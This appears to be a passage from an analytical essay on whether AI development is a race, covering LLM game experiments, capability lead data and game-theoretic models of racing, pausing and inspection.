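In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the race under the same rules (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). They compared seven models, five of them small and cheap, with the human volunteers in two-company races, using 60 records of play for each model and 340 for the volunteers.

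The models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average of 56%, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The models also responded differently to danger. In one set of races, Gemini 3 Flash always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 10%, but did so only 54% of the time when it was 90%. GPT-5-nano chose it 12% to 15% of the time at every level of risk. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose it at low risk and almost never at high risk, which is roughly the best strategy under the payoffs in the table above.

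People varied much more than the copies of any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and the volunteers showed all eleven. Three of these patterns accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's records, and two for all of Claude Opus 5's.

Players can also make unsafe choices at similar average rates but respond differently to their rivals. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe choices about as often as people did, but the rival's last move supplied only 7% of the predictive weight in a statistical model of its choices, compared with 48% for people. The figure was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, which made far fewer unsafe choices than people did.

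Only the two small OpenAI models played races with three to five companies. The table shows their shares of unsafe choices.

| Model | 3 companies | 4 companies | 5 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily safer or more reckless as the number of companies grew. Each percentage comes from only 30 races, and adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies shared a market worth 4 points a round, and safe development cost each of them 1 point. If all of them developed safely, each earned 1 point a round with two companies, earned nothing with four, and lost 0.2 with five. The effect of an extra rival therefore can't be separated from the effect of lower income.

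In races among three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 20% of rounds when it was leading or tied for the lead and in 33% when it was last. For GPT-5.4-nano, the difference was only three percentage points. When the prompt described the company's executive as fond of risk, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe development 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place.

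Pham and colleagues point out that unsafe choices move a company forward, so a company that often makes them is more likely to be ahead. This could produce the reversal even if being ahead had no effect on the next choice. The same problem affects the data on people, where it would tend to hide an effect of falling behind rather than create one.

The AI agents' instructions affected their choices much more than anything that happened in the race. Telling an agent to play an executive who was very fond of risk, instead of a very cautious one, raised the share of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk, measured before the race, were almost unrelated to how they played. An AI agent's behaviour in such a game may therefore reflect its prompt more than the effects of competition.

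It is also unclear how well the agents understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. When the prompt spelled out the immediate consequences of each choice, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%. Stronger models might make fewer mistakes, but these tests don't show how well the seven models in the comparison followed the race.

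### Which predictions hold up

The prediction that competition lowers quality has the best support, because Hill and Stein observed this effect among professionals whose careers were at stake. The volunteers' tendency to follow an unsafe rival is weaker evidence for the same prediction. This evidence doesn't establish that AI companies would neglect safety for the same reason, since unsafe AI could endanger its developers, while a poor protein structure doesn't endanger the scientist who publishes it.

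The TopCoder data support the prediction that people in a large contest try less hard as it grows. None of these studies compared two competitors with three under otherwise equal conditions. Much of the theoretical disagreement is about that comparison, since effort in Loury's model and risk in Polborn's are both highest with two. Testing Loury against Lee and Wilde would also require a race that ends with the first success, in which some groups pay at the start and others pay as they go.

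The evidence on laggards is limited. Zizzo's results count against the claim that a leader always works harder, at least when the gap is small. The AI race experiments weakly support the idea that laggards gamble, but they didn't test whether laggards quit, because players had to choose between two ways of continuing.

None of these studies tests the predictions that models of AI races depend on most: how racers behave when one of them can cause a shared disaster, whether they stop when they see a rival stop, and whether they take more risks when they are hostile to each other. The online race could be adapted to test the first, but one player's setback would have to wipe out everyone's earnings, and the pay per round would have to stay the same as more players joined.

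## Whether AI development is a race to a single breakthrough

AI companies do not compete under fixed rules like those in the experiments, and by late 2026 their competition only partly resembled the races in the models. Their products improved in many steps, and rivals usually caught up within months, though that could change if AI took over most AI research. People disagree most sharply about the payoff for losing, because it determines whether racing is in the racers' own interest.

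### One discovery or many steps

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 on this index, GPT-5.2 (December 2025) scores 154, and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) scores 159. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead. A month later Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top, and no single discovery had ended the competition.

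An index of AI capabilities can rise smoothly while an ability it doesn't measure crosses a threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The first AI that can fully replace a company's researchers might be worth far more to the company than one that falls slightly short, even if their scores are close.

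Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, estimates how much such an AI could widen a lead. Better software has recently doubled what a given amount of computing power can do about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this progress four times as fast, that half of it improves the leader's technology in general, and that a quarter of the extra speed stays with the leader despite imitation. The lead then feeds on itself at a yearly rate of

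$$0.25\times0.5\times(4-1)\times1.4\approx0.53.$$

At that rate, the logarithm of the lead doubles every 1.3 years, so a lead of 10% becomes 21% and then 46%. Sytsma chose the quarter for simplicity, and the result is proportional to it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any one step would be decisive, because very advanced AI might let a country dominate rivals that have today's AI, but not rivals that are only slightly behind. Their view would be weakened if the leader's margin grew as AI did more of the research, and supported if several companies automated their research within months of one another and stayed close.

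Even if there is a threshold, cumulative progress isn't memoryless. Suppose AGI requires ten improvements in a row, each taking a company half a year on average. The table compares this with a single discovery that also takes five years on average.

| | One discovery | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success in the first year | 18% | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance of success in the fifth year, if there was none before | 18% | 36% |
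| Chance of beating an equally fast rival that starts a year later, if the first year brings no breakthrough | 50% | 69% |

The last figure assumes that the company completed two steps in its first year. A two-step lead helps more near the end. If the company has two steps left and its rival has four, the company has an 81% chance of winning. The multi-step models of the 1980s describe AI development better than Loury's model does, because companies can see who is ahead and have a reason to change their effort as the goal approaches. But those models usually assume that a laggard has to complete every step itself, whereas laggards in AI can learn from published research and from the leaders' products.

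### How quickly rivals catch up

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. In data up to mid-2026, the next-longest lead lasted just over three months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, follow proprietary models closely. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag from the date when a proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind when they were released.

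The gap between open and closed models varies by ability. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity than Raschka finds overall. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single number doesn't show which abilities open models lack. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so their leads could be longer.

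These short lags suggest that second place in AI has been worth far more than nothing. But the gap in capability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. If better software doubles the value of computing power every six months, a company four months behind trails by a factor of 1.6. If automated research made progress four times as fast, the same four-month lag would put the company behind by a factor of 6.3.

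Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give further reasons to expect rivals to stay close. Given companies' current security, governments can probably steal their AI models, and competitors can train their own models on a leader's outputs. A state that fears domination might also sabotage or attack the leader's data centres, which would shorten the lead but risk war.

### What a lasting lead would need

Sytsma models a leading and a following economy to find out when a temporary lead becomes permanent. Let $x$ be the gap in the quality of their AI and $z$ the gap in how widely they use it, both in logarithms. If hardware is plentiful and the initial advantage has faded, the gaps change at the rates

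$$\dot x=\lambda_x x+\beta z,\qquad \dot z=\rho x+\lambda_z z.$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much a country learns from using AI, and $\rho$ how much better AI encourages wider use. The coefficients $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are negative if each gap would close by itself, for instance through imitation. In that case the lead still grows if

$$\beta\rho>\lambda_x\lambda_z.$$

If each gap would close at a rate of 20% a year, the right side is 0.04, so the lead grows once $\beta$ and $\rho$ both exceed 0.2. If $\lambda_x$ is positive, better AI speeds up its own improvement, and the lead can grow even without wider use. A hardware shortage slows the leader, but it can also protect the lead if the leader's higher income pays for data centres that the follower can't afford.

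In Sytsma's 4,000 simulations, the leader began with an advantage that lasted between 3 and 24 months. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs, and this share hardly depended on how long the advantage lasted. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs involved self-reinforcing AI progress. Gaps this large were more common when the initial advantage lasted longer.

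These percentages aren't forecasts. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, which made AI progress self-reinforcing in about 62% of the runs. In the runs where the lead grew but stayed below a factor of 100, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years. Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human workers perfectly and that nobody loses control of it.

The simulations suggest that being first by a few months matters much less than whether AI progress accelerates itself faster than rivals can copy it. The public record since 2024 looks roughly like a follower staying three months behind while progress continues at a steady pace. This gives little support to the view that the winner takes everything, but that could change once AI does most of the research.

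### Which costs a company can escape

Companies have to pay for expensive data centres long before they know who will win. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since the release of GPT-4. According to Sytsma, a data centre takes between 15 months and five and a half years to complete, and a chip factory up to six and a half years. Data centres and chip factories are up-front costs, whereas salaries, electricity and short-term rental of computing power are running costs.

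Long contracts are harder to classify. Suppose a company signs a five-year contract to rent computing power at $10 billion a year, and a rival wins after two years. If the company can cancel, it has paid $20 billion. If it can't, it owes another $30 billion, so the contract is an up-front cost even though the company pays in instalments.

A company that loses the race may still be able to use its computing power to serve customers or rent it to someone else. In June, Epoch AI found that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than supply. While that continues, the company can recover part of its investment. If demand collapsed, many companies would want to sell at once, and they would lose much more of what they had spent.

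Large up-front costs limit how many companies can compete at the frontier, but their effect on each company's effort is less clear. Lee and Wilde's finding that rivals spur each firm on requires one firm's success to end everyone's spending. When an AI company releases a new model, its rivals usually keep spending to catch up. Loury's opposite finding doesn't carry over directly either, because it assumes only up-front costs and AI companies also have ongoing ones.

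No single prize-to-cost ratio describes this competition either. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), cites an estimate that AI could be worth up to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide, but customers and other businesses would receive much of that. AI companies also earn money from every generation of products, so some of their spending would make sense even if nobody built AGI. The ratio could be very large or quite small, depending on how much of the benefit and the spending one attributes to the race.

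### The case for racing

Supporters of a race to AGI usually mean a race between countries, especially the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, summarise the case for it in four claims: AGI is feasible soon, the first country to control it could dominate the others, a country's security depends on who gains that power, and other countries are racing or will.

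Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable because either side could break out of it with a rapid burst of automated AI research. He wrote that a government that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". The writer Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence doesn't apply to AGI. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can retaliate if another country attacks. If building AGI amounts to using it, a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes both at length before arguing against them.

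Supporters of racing also say that earlier AGI would bring earlier cures and faster economic growth. They argue that a slowdown would do little for safety, because safety researchers need advanced AI to study and to help them with their work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

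Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also oppose racing, but they give an example in which it would be rational. Suppose the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20% chance China will build one. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it should build the superintelligence, unless inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

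The case for racing depends heavily on what the rival would do. It would be weaker if rivals accepted inspections, if a narrow lead brought little military power, or if a slower pace clearly improved safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research from 2025 that found no public evidence that China was racing to AGI. The discovery of a large, secret state project there would be strong evidence that it was.

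### When racing is a prisoner's dilemma

Abraham and colleagues show that a small change in the estimated danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a problem of coordination. In their model, two countries each choose a normal pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to develop AGI receives $A$ and the other $B$. If either chooses the faster pace, both also lose $c$, the expected cost of the added danger. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of being first, while a country that stays at the normal pace against a faster rival wins with probability $x$, which is less than one half. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

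$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c.$$

The left side is the increase in a country's expected winnings if it alone speeds up. The table shows the payoffs when $A$ is 100, $B$ is 20 and $x$ is 0.3. With these values, the left side is 16.

| | Danger costs each country 10 | Danger costs each country 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the normal pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one speeds up | 66 for the faster, 34 for the slower | 46 for the faster, 14 for the slower |
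| Both speed up | 50 each | 30 each |

When the loss from the danger is 10, a country does better to speed up no matter what its rival does. When the loss is 30, a country does better to match its rival's pace, as in the defensive races of the 1980s models. Two countries that trust each other can then both keep to the normal pace.

In the model, the full danger arises as soon as one country speeds up, so a country can't make the world safer by slowing down alone. If the danger instead reduced payoffs by 10 when one country sped up and by 30 when both did, each country would want to speed up if its rival held back. But it would want to hold back if its rival sped up, because its payoff would then be 34 rather than 30. This is a game of chicken, in which each side hopes the other will give way.

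Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one of them develops AGI. Suppose the danger reduces payoffs by 10, existing AI earns the same at either pace, and each country will speed up permanently if it sees the other do so. The first country to speed up then has an advantage for only one round, but the danger remains. By their formula, both can keep to the normal pace if AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any one round. A round is the time a rival needs to notice and respond, so closer monitoring makes rounds shorter and AGI less likely to arrive in any one of them. Even a prisoner's dilemma therefore needn't lead to a race if the countries can watch each other closely.

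The prisoner's-dilemma view would be weaker if second place were worth nearly as much as first, as the short leads of recent years suggest, or if governments came to think the danger outweighed the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts with a prisoner's dilemma, in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike make the rivalry worse, but adding shared existential risks to the game could make cooperation possible.

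### How much trust a pause needs

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind the case for racing also make a race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would let one country defeat all others, its rivals have a reason to attack before the system is finished. Such an advantage would also require a very rapid jump in capability, and the system would be hardest to control during that jump. Even if the winning country kept control, the few people in charge of the system could threaten the country's democracy.

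They therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why inspections needn't be perfect when a race would do great harm.

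Katzke and Futerman expect inspectors to be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI, partly because it would need enormous data centres. That distinction is hard to draw when the most capable public models are commercial products. More efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would also make inspections harder. Evidence of a reliable way to build superintelligence with little risk of war or loss of control would undermine the trust dilemma itself, because it would make racing alone much more attractive.

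*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how great the danger has to be. Let $W$ be the gain from winning with a safe AI, $D$ the loss in a disaster and $q$ the chance that the winner loses control. If neither side builds, both get 0. A side that builds alone expects $(1-q)W-qD$, so it prefers a joint pause if

$$q>\frac{W}{W+D}.$$

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if a disaster is exactly as bad as winning is good. The essay also points out that the threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing to a rival is.

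But losing still matters when a side isn't sure its rival will pause. The table shows how likely the rival must be to pause before pausing is the better choice, using the essay's payoffs and a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance that the winner loses control | Losing is as bad as winning is good | Losing is as bad as a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pausing is never better | Pausing is never better |
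| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

Fear of domination can make a pause much harder to reach, but it doesn't turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. The essay accepts that verification and mutual assurance are the hard part.

Readers of the essay also objected that leaders who expect AGI to save them from ageing and death might value winning almost as much as they fear a disaster, which would raise the threshold. But if even the loser's AI could cause a disaster, pausing could be the better choice whatever the rival did. The essay's conclusion would fail if decision-makers thought the chance of losing control was below their own threshold. The essay cites public estimates of at least 10% from Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, but these don't show how either would weigh a disaster against victory.

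### Whether restraint changes the rival's choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. They lower the payoff for both racing, because such a race is dangerous, and the payoff for racing alone, because a lead may not bring domination. Each country then gets 3 if both hold back or if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races.

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Their case against racing therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If racing would certainly provoke the rival to race too, holding back is better when the rival would respond to restraint by holding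 back more than one-third of the time. If the rival had a 25% chance of holding back even against a racing country, its chance of holding back in response to restraint would have to be above 50%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the world was not yet in a race to AGI. They noted that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were releasing open-weight models. Some of this still held in late 2026, when Amazon released Ergo's weights. Evidence that a rival had sped up while others were visibly holding back would greatly weaken their argument. They don't say whether a country should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

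Katja Grace distinguishes what people do from what is in their interest. Chess champions may play chess energetically, but they aren't in a chess tournament if all the prizes are for checkers. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) compares AI developers to cities that hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and the fact that other cities are pulling theirs in doesn't show that a city should want one.

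Whether AI development is really a race matters because people cite the race to justify risking other people's lives and to dismiss attempts at coordination. Both arguments hold only if moving faster benefits the developer who does it. Grace's Trojan horse comparison doesn't show how likely an AI system is to be dangerous. If developers could reliably check their systems before using them, being first would be much safer, and AI development might be a race after all.
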